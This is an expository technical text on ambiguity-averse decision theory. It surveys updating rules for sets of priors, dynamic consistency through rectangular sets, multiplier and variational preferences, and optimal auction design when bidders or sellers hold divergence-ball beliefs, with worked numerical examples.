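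A surprising event can instead widen the set. In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. An investor who held one precise model and updated by Bayes' rule would have kept that model. In Hill's example, the model is at the lowest level of a ranking, and higher levels add first other models with the same parameters, then models with other parameters. The investor discards the original model because it gave the event a probability below 0.05, then uses the wider sets and so acts on less precise beliefs than before the crisis.

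Divergence balls fit this scheme because balls of increasing radius around P are nested. For a Kullback-Leibler ball, raising the threshold moves the result from prior-by-prior updating towards maximum likelihood. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.05, a threshold of zero gives complete ignorance. At a threshold of 0.15, the updated probability of an event with P(A|E) = 1/2 ranges from 0.20 to 0.80. At about 0.17, the highest threshold that any belief in the ball can pass, only 1/2 remains. In the contamination model, a threshold cannot narrow the updated set. It either leaves enough beliefs to produce the whole set or rejects all of them, so the set still grows over repeated coin tosses.

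Hill's framework includes prior-by-prior updating and maximum likelihood as special cases, partly because it leaves the person to set a threshold for every event and every level. Hill shows that the person's choices reveal these thresholds in principle, but someone who wants to use the rule still has to pick them.

### Priors that data can only partly revise

The disputes about updating arise because the beliefs in a set assign different probabilities to the data. Some statistical problems allow a set whose beliefs all assign the data the same probability.

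Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, apply robust Bayesian analysis to models whose parameters the data cannot fully determine, and pick the estimate with the lowest worst-case expected loss. In one example, the data determine the variances of wage and employment growth and the covariance between them, but many combinations of supply and demand produce the same figures. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the elasticity of labour supply can be anything from 0.5 to 2. More data would not narrow this range, which econometricians call the identified set.

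A prior for such a model has two parts: beliefs about the variances and covariance, which the data revise, and beliefs about where the elasticity lies within its identified set, which the data never revise. Giacomini and colleagues use a single prior for the first part. For the second, they use a Kullback-Leibler ball around a benchmark distribution, perhaps one based on earlier microeconomic studies. The likelihood does not depend on the second part, so the data have the same probability under every prior in the set. Maximum likelihood updating therefore discards no priors and gives the same result as prior-by-prior updating. The radius of the ball around the benchmark also stays the same, however surprising the data are.

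One suggested way to choose the radius is to ask for an interval of plausible prior means for some parameter and take the ball that matches it. As the radius grows, the benchmark matters less. If the variances and covariance are known to have the values above and the loss is squared error, the estimate tends to 1.25, the midpoint of the identified set, for any benchmark that covers the whole range.

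Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when one can legitimately judge actions by the updated set rather than whole plans by the original set. Statisticians call these criteria conditional and ex ante Γ-minimax, respectively. In Lim's example, a policy's effect in a trial population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The policymaker also believes the target effect averages zero, so approving the policy has an expected value of exactly 0 before any data are seen.

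Suppose that a report on the trial effect is right 90% of the time. After a report of −2, the worst prior in the set puts the target effects at −3 and 3, and the expected effect of approval is −2.4. After a report of 2, the worst prior puts them at −1 and 1, and the expected effect is 0.8. The two reports are equally likely, so the average worst case is −0.8, and a policy that was neutral becomes a bad one just because a report is expected. The calculation combines an effect of −3 from one prior with an effect of 1 from another, although the policymaker's belief that the effects average zero excludes that combination.

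Lim's condition for avoiding this, Aumann plausibility, generalises the fact that a single Bayesian's posteriors average back to the prior. It requires that the averages formed by choosing one belief from each updated set, weighted by the probabilities of the data, make up exactly the original set. Lim proves that, if all priors agree on the probability of the data, this holds exactly when the original set fixes the probability of each identified set and allows any combination of beliefs within the identified sets, with a separate set of beliefs for each. The ball in *Estimation under Ambiguity* has this form, as does contamination applied within each identified set. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the whole prior does not, because its members generally disagree about the probabilities of the identified sets, which are the part of the prior that data revise.

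Aumann plausibility rules out strict dilation of events about the unknown parameter. The lowest probabilities after the news must average to the lowest probability before it, so they cannot all be smaller. In the two-coin example, the set fails this condition because it requires the second coin to have the same bias whether the first lands heads or tails. If the two biases could differ, the chance of a match would already range from 0 to 1 before the toss, so the toss could not widen the range.

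The condition also restores the value of free information. David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that one experiment is more informative than another exactly when every Bayesian does at least as well with it in every decision problem. Lim extends the theorem to people who judge actions by the updated set, provided their priors satisfy the condition. The result covers payoffs that depend only on the parameter and the action, so it excludes a ticket that pays when the data and the parameter match, like a bet on the two coins.

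## Keeping plans consistent over time

Lim's condition concerns a single choice after a single set of data. The same conflict can arise for anyone who makes a plan, learns something and is then free to revise the plan. In the four-state example, let the ambiguity set be the contamination model with η = 0.1, and suppose the person will soon learn which of the cells {1,2} and {3,4} has occurred. Here are the worst-case expected payoffs of two options:

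| Option | Payoffs in states 1 to 4 | Before the news | After {1,2} | After {3,4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 4.50 | 1.64 | 7.64 |
| g | 1.7, 1.7, 7.7, 7.7 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.70 |

Before the news, the person prefers f, but after either piece of news they prefer g. They can therefore predict that they will want to switch to g whatever they learn.

Before the news, f has a higher expected payoff than g under every belief in the set. It pays 2.3 more than g in states 2 and 4 and 1.7 less in states 1 and 3. Every belief gives {2,4} a probability of at least 0.45, so f is ahead by at least 0.1 in expectation. After {1,2}, however, the probability of state 2 can be as low as 0.41, which puts f behind g. This happens under the belief with all its contamination on state 1. After {3,4}, f does worst under the belief with all its contamination on state 3. No single belief can have all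 its contamination on both states, so the two later judgments use different beliefs.

A trader could exploit this reversal. Someone who holds g would pay 0.05 to exchange it for f before the news and 0.03 to switch back afterwards, ending up with g minus 0.08 in every state. A person who foresees the second trade could refuse the first or try to bind themselves to f, but the maxmin rule alone does not determine which they would do.

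### Rectangular sets

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) identify the sets that avoid such reversals, which they call rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every belief formed by combining one member's probabilities for the cells with conditional probabilities inside each cell taken from any member, possibly a different one for each cell. With more than two dates, this must hold at every step.

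Their theorem concerns a person whose choices fit the maxmin model at every date and depend only on what can still happen. It also assumes that the person's tastes are stable and that no possible event is negligible in their choices. Those choices are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the person updates it prior by prior. Dynamic consistency means that if two plans agree up to today, and one will be at least as good tomorrow whatever the news, then it is at least as good today. Prior-by-prior updating is therefore the only rule in the previous section that can keep these choices dynamically consistent.

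With a rectangular set, we can calculate a worst case backwards:

worst case today = minimum over cell probabilities of the sum of Q(cell) × (worst case after that cell).

A worst-case expectation can be computed directly or in two stages, first within each cell of the partition and then across cells. For any set of beliefs, the two-stage value is no higher than the direct one, because no belief's conditional expectation is below the worst case in its cell. The two values are equal if the set contains the belief that combines the worst cell probabilities with the worst conditional beliefs, which rectangularity guarantees.

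Conversely, dynamic consistency makes today's value an increasing function of tomorrow's values, and Epstein and Schneider show that this function is a minimum over cell probabilities. The set of all combinations therefore represents the same choices as the original set. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, only one closed, convex set can represent those choices, so the original set must already contain every combination.

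Suppose beliefs about three states are drawn as points in a triangle, and the person first learns whether state 3 occurred. A rectangular set is then a four-sided region with two sides parallel to the edge opposite corner 3 and two sides on rays from that corner. The hexagon, the circle and the rounded triangles of the phi-divergence balls don't have this shape, and the contamination set isn't rectangular either, because it is a smaller copy of the whole triangle.

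Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the person learns first, so Lim warns that calling a set "rectangular" can mislead. If a statistician combines a set of priors with one known likelihood, the resulting set is rectangular when the parameter is learned before the data. In practice the data come first, and the same set is usually not rectangular in that order.

### Why divergence balls are not rectangular

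Kato and colleagues give a counterexample for the contamination model. With η = 0.1, the set contains (0.275, 0.275, 0.225, 0.225), which gives the cell {1,2} a probability of 0.55. It also contains (0.275, 0.225, 0.275, 0.225), which gives the first state in each cell a conditional probability of 0.55. Combining the first belief's cell probabilities with the second's conditional probabilities gives state 4 a probability of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. This is below the contamination model's floor of 0.225, so the combined belief lies outside the set.

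For a Kullback-Leibler ball, the reason is the entropy chain rule:

D(Q‖P) = (divergence of the cell probabilities) + sum over cells of Q(cell) × (divergence of the conditionals in that cell).

The radius limits total divergence, so a belief that departs further from P on the cell probabilities must stay closer to P within the cells. A rectangular set would need separate limits on the two. In the ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case belief for f uses 0.068 of the divergence on the cell probabilities and 0.032 on the conditionals. After the news, prior-by-prior updating allows a divergence of up to 0.211 within the cell that occurred, because another belief in the original ball uses its divergence there. The ranking of f and g then reverses again. Before the news f is worth 3.40 and g 3.38, but g is worth more after either cell, with 1.70 against 0.75 after {1,2} and 7.70 against 6.75 after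 {3,4}.

### Enlarging the set

Any set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, which we get by adding all the missing combinations of cell probabilities and conditionals. For the contamination model, Kato and colleagues show that the enlarged set's cell probabilities are those of P with contamination weight η, and its conditionals in each cell are those of P with the larger weight η′ that prior-by-prior updating gives. The enlarged set therefore has the same cell probabilities as the original and the same updated sets after any news.

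In the example, η′ is 0.182. The worst cell probabilities for f are 0.55 and 0.45, so its value before the news becomes

0.55 × 1.636 + 0.45 × 7.636 = 4.34.

The value of g stays at 4.40, because its payoffs depend only on the cell. The person now prefers g at every stage, and the trader has nothing to exploit. The enlargement costs f only 0.16. It costs more with the other balls of radius 0.1:

| Set | Value of f in the original set | Value of f in the smallest rectangular set |
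|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 4.50 | 4.34 |
| Total variation | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Chi-squared | 3.86 | 3.11 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 3.40 | 2.43 |

Kato and colleagues also say that rectangularity is compatible with dilation, by which they mean that the contamination weight still rises with each observation. Strict dilation of a given event cannot occur in the enlarged set, because the event's lowest probability before the news is an average of its lowest probabilities afterwards. The event {1,3}, for instance, dilates in the original set, but in the enlarged set it has the wider range, 0.41 to 0.59, from the start, so news no longer makes the person less sure about it.

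The probability of {1,2} still ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, although P assigns the two events the same probability. The enlarged set is therefore no longer rearrangement invariant. Paying 0, 6, 4 and 10 in the four states instead of 0, 4, 6 and 10 leaves the distribution under P unchanged but lowers the value from 4.34 to 4.25. The averaging theorem still holds for the partition that the news reveals, but it fails for some others.

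Kato and colleagues' claim that their set "only slightly dilates" the original is fair for two periods but not for many. Suppose an option pays 1 for each head in a series of fair coin tosses, and the person sees every toss. With η = 0.1, ten tosses are worth 4.5 under the original contamination set and a thousand are worth 450. In the enlarged set, the contamination weight on the next toss soon approaches 1, as it does after updating, so ten tosses are worth 1.88 and a thousand are worth 1.89.

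The problem is worse for Kullback-Leibler balls. Hansen and Sargent (2022) prove in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that if a cell is so unlikely that updating on it gives complete ignorance, the enlarged set must allow every belief inside that cell. At η = 0.1, news with eleven equally likely outcomes is enough to leave every conditional belief unrestricted. In continuous time, with shocks that follow Brownian motion, a distortion of any size adds almost nothing to the total divergence if it is brief enough. A rectangular set must allow such distortions one after another, so it contains every model that is absolutely continuous with respect to the reference model over finite intervals, whatever the original radius.

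Enlarging the set of beliefs can also discard known facts. In Epstein and Schneider's example, based on Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and the person will first learn whether the ball is yellow. Bet IV, on black or yellow, wins with a known chance of 2/3, while bet III, on red or yellow, has a lowest chance of 1/2, so the person initially prefers IV. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the lowest chance is 0.40 for bet III and 0.33 for bet IV, and the preference reverses. The smallest rectangular set removes the reversal because the lowest chance under it is 0.44 for bet IV and 0.50 for bet III from the start. The person then prefers III to IV, contrary to Ellsberg's finding, and treats a known chance of 2/3 as if it might be 0.44. Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in settings like this one, but they see no such difficulty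 in most applications in macroeconomics and finance.

They defend enlargement by distinguishing the set of probability laws that a person considers possible from the set that represents the person's preferences. The second set also reflects backward induction, so it can contain beliefs that the person would not call possible. Hansen and Sargent object that the resulting plan may be inadmissible relative to the first set, meaning that some other plan does at least as well under every belief in that set and better under at least one. This happens in the example above, where using the enlarged contamination set leads the person to choose g, although f has the higher expected payoff under every belief the person started with.

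### Specifying doubt one step at a time

An easier way to get a rectangular set is to give up the original ball and directly specify a set of beliefs about each next step. Epstein and Schneider note that rectangularity places no restriction on these one-step sets, and that multiplying them out always produces a rectangular set. Their "ambiguous random walk" moves up or down by one unit, and the chance of moving up can be anything in a fixed interval, whatever happened before. They suggest putting a relative-entropy ball around each one-step belief as another way to specify the sets.

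With a contamination weight of 0.1 at every step, a thousand coin tosses are again worth 450. In the four-state example, f is worth 1.80 after {1,2}, 7.80 after {3,4} and, by coincidence, 4.50 beforehand. The person now prefers f to g throughout, whereas with the enlarged set they prefer g throughout. Dynamic consistency alone therefore does not determine whether a cautious person should take f or g.

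This set leaves out beliefs that the original set included, such as the one with all its contamination on state 1. It also rules out learning from the tosses, since the chance of heads ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 on every toss regardless of the results so far. The length of a step also matters, because a weight of 0.1 for each toss represents more doubt than a weight of 0.1 for each pair of tosses.

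### A penalty instead of a radius

The penalty version of the Kullback-Leibler problem, which economists call multiplier preferences, avoids reversals without any enlargement. It values an option at

minimum over Q of { E_Q[π] + θD(Q‖P) } = −θ log E_P[exp(−π/θ)],

with θ fixed in advance. By the chain rule, the penalty on Q is θ times the divergence of the cell probabilities, plus θ times the average divergence inside the cells. Extra divergence in one cell does not use up anything that another cell needs, because there is no total to keep to. We can therefore minimise within each cell separately, replace the payoffs in the cell by the resulting value, and minimise over the cell probabilities with the same θ. At θ = 8, f is worth 1.75 after {1,2}, 7.75 after {3,4} and 4.20 beforehand. The corresponding values for g are 1.70, 7.70 and 4.15, so the person prefers f at every stage.

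Other penalties generally lack this property. A chi-squared penalty, for example, values payoffs at mean − variance/(4θ) as long as no likelihood ratio hits zero. At θ = 10, the payoffs 0, 4, 8, 8 are worth 4.725 when we evaluate them all at once and 4.717 when we work backwards through the cells. In a companion to their static paper, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) give a general condition on penalties for consistency over time, which multiplier preferences meet but mean-variance preferences do not.

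The static paper by Maccheroni and colleagues, which introduced variational preferences, covers both the penalty and the fixed radius. The person values each option at the minimum of E_Q[π] + c(Q) over beliefs Q, where c is convex. This gives the maxmin rule if c is 0 on a set and infinite outside it, and multiplier preferences if c is θ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The axioms are those of Gilboa and Schmeidler, except for a weaker condition on mixing two options with a sure payoff. The ranking of the two mixtures may depend on the weight given to the sure payoff, but not on its size.

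The degree of caution therefore depends on the size of the stakes. Someone with θ = 8 values f at 4.20, but values an option that pays ten times as much in every state at only 11.0. With a fixed radius, the second value would be exactly ten times the first. A θ that seems reasonable for small decisions can produce extreme caution in large ones.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows that Savage's sure-thing principle, which does not involve entropy, singles out the Kullback-Leibler penalty among variational preferences. Adding the principle to the variational axioms gives only multiplier preferences. A person with these preferences behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with belief P who applies the extra transformation −exp(−u/θ) to utility. Their plans stay consistent over time because Bayesian updating keeps expected utility consistent.

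Multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, which limits what they can describe. Ellsberg's choices in the three-colour urn violate that principle, so multiplier preferences cannot produce them if the colours are the states. They can produce a related pattern with two urns, one of which has known proportions, because the penalty's extra transformation of utility does not apply to known odds. At θ = 8, a bet that pays 10 with a known chance of 1/2 is worth 5, while the same bet on a colour in the unknown urn that has probability 1/2 under P is worth 3.53. If every option depends only on states with unknown odds, however, observers cannot distinguish doubt about the odds from ordinary risk aversion.

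### Carrying the remaining divergence forward

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) prove in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* that for each plan that is optimal with a given radius, there is a θ at which the penalty version has the same solution. For f alone, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to θ ≈ 7.83. The matching θ varies from problem to problem, so the radius and penalty rules can rank other options differently.

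Hansen and colleagues also show how to make the fixed-radius problem recursive. The person keeps track of how much divergence is left, which they call continuation entropy. If r is the amount available today, the worst case comes from choosing the cell probabilities and an amount for each cell, subject to

(divergence of the cell probabilities) + sum over cells of Q(cell) × (amount for that cell) = r.

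Tomorrow's set is then a ball whose radius is the divergence allotted to the cell that occurred. For the option f with r = 0.1, the cell probabilities use 0.068, leaving 0.032 in either cell. The option is worth 1.50 after {1,2} and 7.50 after {3,4}. Weighting these values by the worst-case cell probabilities, 0.683 and 0.317, gives today's value of 3.40. Prior-by-prior updating does not preserve this equality because it allows a divergence of 0.211 in either cell, as if none had been used on the cell probabilities.

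The method relies on swapping the order of maximising over plans and minimising over beliefs, which can fail if the person cannot mix options. Suppose only f and g are available. The person starts with f, which is worth 3.40 while g is worth 3.38. After {1,2}, f is worth 1.50 and g is worth 1.70, so they still switch. If they can mix, the best plan is about half of each and is worth 3.46. The divergence radius remaining in either cell is then about 0.011. At that radius, f, g and every mixture of them are worth the same, so the person has no reason to abandon the plan.

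Epstein and Schneider object that the person's choices now depend on events that did not happen. Their example is a consumer who faces the same wealth and prices in two situations, but saves differently because prices would have differed had some other event occurred. In the four-state example, after {1,2}, the payoffs 0 and 4 are worth 1.50 if {3,4} would have paid 6 and 10, but only 1.12 if {3,4} would have paid 0 and 4. In the second case, the worst-case belief leaves the cell probabilities unchanged, so the whole 0.1 remains. They add that it is not enough for the model to justify one optimal plan, because a Bayesian who held the worst-case belief would choose the same plan.

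Hansen and colleagues reply that using a rectangular set is also a commitment, and that Epstein and Schneider do not explain why anyone would commit to a particular one. If the original set represents someone's beliefs, inconvenience over time is a weak reason to dismiss them. Enlarging a set makes it less informative, and for entropy-based sets they call the enlargement "immense". They also construct a rectangular set that supports the same decisions, by limiting the distortion at each date. But those limits come from solving the original problem in advance, so they are not an independent description of belief.

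Neither side removes the other's difficulty. However, the objection does not apply to the penalty version if θ is a fixed feature of the person, because each cell's value then depends only on payoffs in that cell. It applies again if the person recalculates θ for every plan to match a chosen radius.

### Doubting several models at once

Later work combines a rectangular set with a penalty. Hansen and Sargent distinguish ambiguity about which of several "structured" models to use from the fear that all of them are misspecified. A structured model has a few interpretable parameters, such as the persistence of economic growth, which may drift over time within limits. Hansen and Sargent make the set of structured models rectangular by limiting how fast divergence can build up at each moment, rather than its total. The person may also consider any unstructured model, at a penalty proportional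 to its divergence from the nearest structured one. Both parts are recursive, so the combination is consistent over time.

As a small example of this, suppose the structured models come from a contamination weight of 0.1 at each of the two steps, and let θ = 8. Before the news, the value of f is 3.73, compared with 4.50 for the set alone and 4.20 for the penalty alone. The value of f is 1.56 after {1,2} and 7.56 after {3,4}, and g is better than f at every stage.

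The separation also allows a check that the statistician I. J. Good recommended in 1952, accepting a worst-case rule only if its least favourable prior is reasonable. Hansen and Sargent apply this check to the worst-case structured model, where a person can judge whether the parameters are believable. The enlarged Kullback-Leibler ball usually fails the check, because its worst case tends to be a belief outside the original ball.

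Another approach puts one entropy penalty on departures from each model and a second on departures from the weights given to the models. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves that the two merge into a single entropy penalty if and only if their parameters are equal. The "if" part is the chain rule again, applied to models instead of cells. With equal parameters, the person behaves as if they doubted only the average of the models, so the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification no longer affects their choices. Among divergences built from powers, only relative entropy allows the merger.

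*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) combines a set and a penalty in the opposite way from Hansen and Sargent. Its "constrained multiplier" preferences start from one model, exclude some departures from it and penalise the rest by their Kullback-Leibler divergence. This lets a researcher express more trust in some features of the model than in others, which a plain entropy penalty cannot do. The paper derives the rule from axioms for estimation problems. If the rule were applied over several dates, the penalty would still split by the chain rule, but excluding departures could cause reversals unless the set of permitted models was rectangular.

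## Auctions with bidders or sellers who hold such sets

A seller offers one object to two bidders. Each bidder knows their own value for the object but not the rival's, and the two values are drawn independently from the same distribution. In Baik and Hwang's model, the seller has the single belief P about each value, while each bidder's set of beliefs about the rival's value is a divergence ball around P. Everyone is risk-neutral. In the calculations below, P is uniform between 0 and 1, the bidder with the higher value gets the object, and there is no reserve price (minimum bid) unless one is mentioned.

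Without ambiguity, Roger Myerson's 1981 revenue equivalence theorem implies that all auctions in which the bidder with the higher value wins and a bidder with value 0 has an expected payoff of zero yield the same expected revenue, here 1/3. Ambiguity breaks this equality because a bidder's worst case depends on how payments vary with the rival's value.

### Insuring the bidders

Bose and colleagues look for the best auction among all those in which two bidders act simultaneously. If the bidders' set contains every belief the seller holds, the seller can do no better than a full insurance auction, in which a bidder's payoff does not depend on the rival. Since winners get the object, the seller has to pay the losers.

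The proof starts from any auction in which bidders have no reason to misstate their values. For a bidder with a given value, K is the lowest expected payoff over the beliefs in the bidder's set. For each possible value of the rival, the seller adds a charge equal to the bidder's payoff minus K, or a refund if that is negative, so the bidder gets K for certain. This is in effect a bet between the seller and the bidder on the rival's value. The expected charge is at least zero under every belief in the set, because no belief gives an expected payoff below K. A bidder with a different value therefore gains no more than before by imitating this one. Because P is also in the set, the seller expects to collect at least as much as before, and strictly more unless P is a worst-case belief.

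Under the contamination model, the best auction is always a full insurance auction. Bose and colleagues give a simple version in which the winner pays their own bid and every bidder gets a gift that grows with their bid. With η = 0.1, the gift for a bid of b is 0.45b², and bidding one's value is optimal. A bidder with value 0.8 then gets a gift of 0.288 whether they win or lose, and winning adds nothing because the price equals the value. Expected revenue is (1 + η)/3, or about 0.367.

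More ambiguity therefore benefits the seller. It can also make the outcome more efficient, because a seller who may set a reserve price chooses a lower one, and the object goes unsold less often. The reserve price falls from 0.5 without ambiguity to 0.474 at η = 0.1, while expected revenue rises from 0.417 to 0.434. At η = 1 the seller sets no reserve price and takes the whole surplus.

Sellers rarely run such auctions. The nearest example Bose and colleagues cite is the Amsterdam auction, which pays a premium to the losing finalist. They call this mismatch between theory and practice a puzzle and suggest that the maxmin rule may be the wrong model, or that ambiguity may matter little in real markets. Ordinary risk aversion leads to a different auction. They cite a 1984 analysis by Eric Maskin and John Riley in which a seller facing risk-averse bidders generally gains by leaving all but the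 highest type with some risk. In one of its cases, full insurance earns strictly less than a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid.

### From a payment schedule to two numbers

Baik and Hwang ask which auction is best if the seller cannot use full insurance. For each value a bidder might have, the seller must choose a payment for each of the rival's infinitely many possible values. Baik and Hwang show that two payments are enough, one for winning and one for losing.

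The first step replaces a bidder's payments when winning with their average under P, and does the same for the payments when losing. This leaves the seller's expected revenue unchanged and, by the averaging theorem, cannot lower the bidder's worst case.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's bid, and bidding one's value is optimal whatever one believes about the rival. A bidder with value 0.8 wins against any lower value and, under the reference belief, pays 0.4 on average when they win. If the bidder holds a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 around that belief, their worst-case expected payoff is 0.207. If they instead paid exactly 0.4 whenever they won, the worst case would be 0.242.

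The seller can collect the gain, but only up to a limit, because bidders can pretend to have lower values. Write X(θ) for the probability under P that a bidder with value θ wins, and X_min(θ) for the lowest probability of this over the ball. By imitating someone with a slightly lower value z, the bidder gets at least that person's worst case plus (θ − z) × X_min(z). Adding up these small steps gives a lower bound on the bidder's worst-case payoff,

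U(θ) = ∫ X_min(z) dz, from 0 to θ.

Under the Kullback-Leibler ball, U is 0.179 for a bidder with value 0.8. The seller can therefore raise both of this bidder's payments by 0.242 − 0.179 = 0.063.

Changing the payments for one value could tempt bidders with other values to pretend to have that value. Baik and Hwang prove that this doesn't happen if payments depend only on winning or losing, winning is at least as good as losing, and every bidder's worst case equals U. Bose and colleagues' argument does not cover this case because it relies on insuring the bidder completely.

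Let w and l be the payoffs from winning and losing. The remaining problem for each value is to

minimise X·w + (1 − X)·l subject to X_min·w + (1 − X_min)·l = U and w ≥ l,

together with any further limit on payments. The first expression is what the seller expects to leave to the bidder.

For a value of 0.8 under contamination with η = 0.1, X is 0.8, X_min is 0.72 and U is 0.288. Suppose the seller lowers w by 0.28 and raises l by 0.72. The bidder's worst case is unchanged, because the expected loss when winning, 0.72 × 0.28, equals the expected gain when losing, 0.28 × 0.72. The seller thinks this bidder wins with probability 0.8, so she expects to save 0.8 × 0.28 and pay 0.2 × 0.72, a net gain of 0.08. The seller should therefore bring w and l as close together as the rules allow, which means full insurance if there are no further rules.

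### Limits that select familiar auctions

If the seller may not pay losers, l can be at most 0, and the best choice is l = 0. Among auctions in which the bidder with the higher value wins, the first-price auction is the one where losers pay nothing and the winner pays an amount determined by their own value.

If the winner may not pay more than the same bidder would have paid on losing, the best choice is the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their own bid, win or lose. This restriction suits contests for a prize, where contestants spend their effort whether they win or not. The restriction also allows the war of attrition, in which the loser pays their own bid and the winner pays the loser's bid, and the sad loser auction, in which only the loser pays.

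The table gives the results for contamination with η = 0.1.

| Auction | Payoff from winning, value 0.8 | Payoff from losing, value 0.8 | Expected revenue from this bidder | Expected revenue overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.352 | 0.367 |
| First-price | 0.400 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| All-pay | 0.512 | −0.288 | 0.288 | 0.300 |
| Sad loser | 0.800 | −1.029 | 0.206 | 0.196 |

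The bidder's worst case is 0.288 in every row, and revenue falls as the two payoffs move apart. The war of attrition is not in the table because the winner's payment depends on the rival's bid. Its expected revenue is 0.261, also below the all-pay auction's.

Partial payments to losers give a mixture of the first two rows. If the seller can pay a loser at most 0.1, bidders with values up to 0.47 get full insurance. Bidders with higher values get 0.1 if they lose and more if they win, as if they had bid in a first-price auction with a reserve price of 0.47 and then received 0.1 regardless of the result. Expected revenue is 0.349. Amsterdam auctions also make only partial payments to losers. The losing finalist gets 10 to 30% of the amount by which their bid exceeds the price at which the first stage ended.

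Baik and Hwang answer part of the puzzle by showing that the first-price auction is the best choice for sellers who avoid paying losers, though they do not explain why sellers avoid it. They also point out that the first-price auction has a practical advantage, because its rules are the same whatever the bidders believe. To set the gifts in a full insurance auction, a seller has to know the bidders' ambiguity sets.

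Under contamination, the seller can also decide when to keep the object. The first-price and all-pay auctions remain best in their classes. Only bidders with values of at least 0.5 take part in either auction, which requires a minimum bid of just 0.225 in the all-pay auction. Expected revenue rises to 0.417 in the first-price auction and 0.375 in the all-pay auction.

### The tie with the second-price auction

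Under contamination, the second-price auction has the same expected revenue as the first-price auction, 0.333. This is higher than one might have expected, and it is the most the second-price auction could earn, because no auction in which losers receive nothing does better than the first-price auction.

Averaging the payment over the event of winning gains nothing in this case, because it changes neither the bidder's expected payoff under P nor the lowest possible payoff. The worst-case expected payoff under contamination depends only on these two numbers. In the second-price auction, a bidder with value 0.8 has an expected payoff of 0.32 under P and a lowest possible payoff of 0, from losing, so the worst-case expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.288.

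In a first-price auction, a bidder with value θ bids θ − U(θ)/X_min(θ). Contamination lowers the probability of winning by the same 10% for every value below 1, so the reduction cancels in the ratio and the bid is θ/2, as it would be without ambiguity. Bidders think they are less likely to win, but raising their bid improves their chances by the same proportion as before.

The tie does not hold for a Kullback-Leibler ball. With a radius of 0.1, the probability of beating the rival falls from 0.8 to 0.60 for a bidder with value 0.8, a loss of about a quarter. For a bidder with value 0.4, it falls from 0.4 to 0.19, a loss of more than half. Low bids are therefore less attractive relative to high bids than they are under P, so bidders bid more. The first-price bid at value 0.8 rises from 0.400 to 0.504, while second-price bids do not change.

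| Bidders' set, η = 0.1 | Full insurance | First-price | Second-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Total variation | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.310 |

The first-price auction raises at least as much revenue as the second-price auction for every ball that Baik and Hwang's theorem covers. Kin Chung Lo found the same ranking in 1998 for sets that bound the likelihood ratio. The ranking can change if bidders hold other sets, as Baik and Hwang note, citing a 2012 paper by Bodoh-Creed.

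A small example confirms this. Suppose bidders consider P and one other belief, under which the rival's value is below 1/2 with probability 1/2, between 1/2 and 3/4 with probability 1/8, and above 3/4 with probability 3/8, spread evenly within each range. The second belief never gives a higher probability of winning than P, so everyone bids as if it were true. Under this belief, a bidder with a value just above 1/2 gains little by raising their bid, because the rival is unlikely to have a value in that range. The seller's expected revenue under P drops to 0.324 in the first-price auction and stays at 0.333 in the second-price one. The bidders' set is not rearrangement invariant, so it is neither a phi-divergence ball nor a contamination model.

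### A seller who doubts P

In Baik and Hwang's later paper, the seller holds the set instead of the bidders, and judges an auction by its lowest expected revenue over that set. The bidders believe P, so they bid in the standard way. All four common auctions have an expected revenue of 1/3 under P, but their lowest expected revenues differ.

The set contains beliefs about both values together, and the main assumption is rearrangement invariance. In these auctions, revenue rises with either bidder's value. If a belief's likelihood ratios are rearranged so that the high ones fall on low values and the low ones on high values, the new belief, called a decreasing rearrangement, is still in the set and its expected revenue is no higher. The seller can therefore find the worst case by considering only beliefs whose likelihood ratio falls as either value rises. Baik and Hwang also consider a seller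 who is sure that the two values are independent, and prove that some decreasing rearrangement always preserves independence.

In a first-price auction, a bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.4 against any rival with a lower value. In a second-price auction, the same bidder pays the rival's value. The first-price auction collects more from this bidder when the rival's value is below 0.4, and less when it is between 0.4 and 0.8. The two expected payments are equal under P. A belief that shifts weight towards weak rivals favours the first-price auction, and since the same holds for every value the bidder might have, the first-price auction's worst-case revenue is at least as high as the second-price auction's. The general requirement, which Baik and Hwang call a weak single-crossing condition, is that as the rival's value rises, one auction's payment starts at or above the other's and crosses it at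 most once.

By this test, the first-price auction ranks at or above the second-price and all-pay auctions, and both of those rank at or above the war of attrition. The comparison between the second-price auction and the war of attrition needs a mild condition on P, which the uniform distribution meets. Making bidders pay the rival's bid instead of their own lowers the seller's worst case. Making losers pay also lowers it, because bidders mostly lose to strong rivals, and the worst-case belief makes strong rivals unlikely.

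The table gives the seller's worst-case revenue for two sets with η = 0.1. In the first, the seller is sure that both values are drawn independently from the same contaminated version of P. The second is a Kullback-Leibler ball around the joint distribution of the two values.

| Auction | Independent contamination | Joint Kullback-Leibler ball |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.315 | 0.279 |
| All-pay | 0.300 | 0.243 |
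| Second-price | 0.270 | 0.233 |
| War of attrition | 0.270 | 0.141 |

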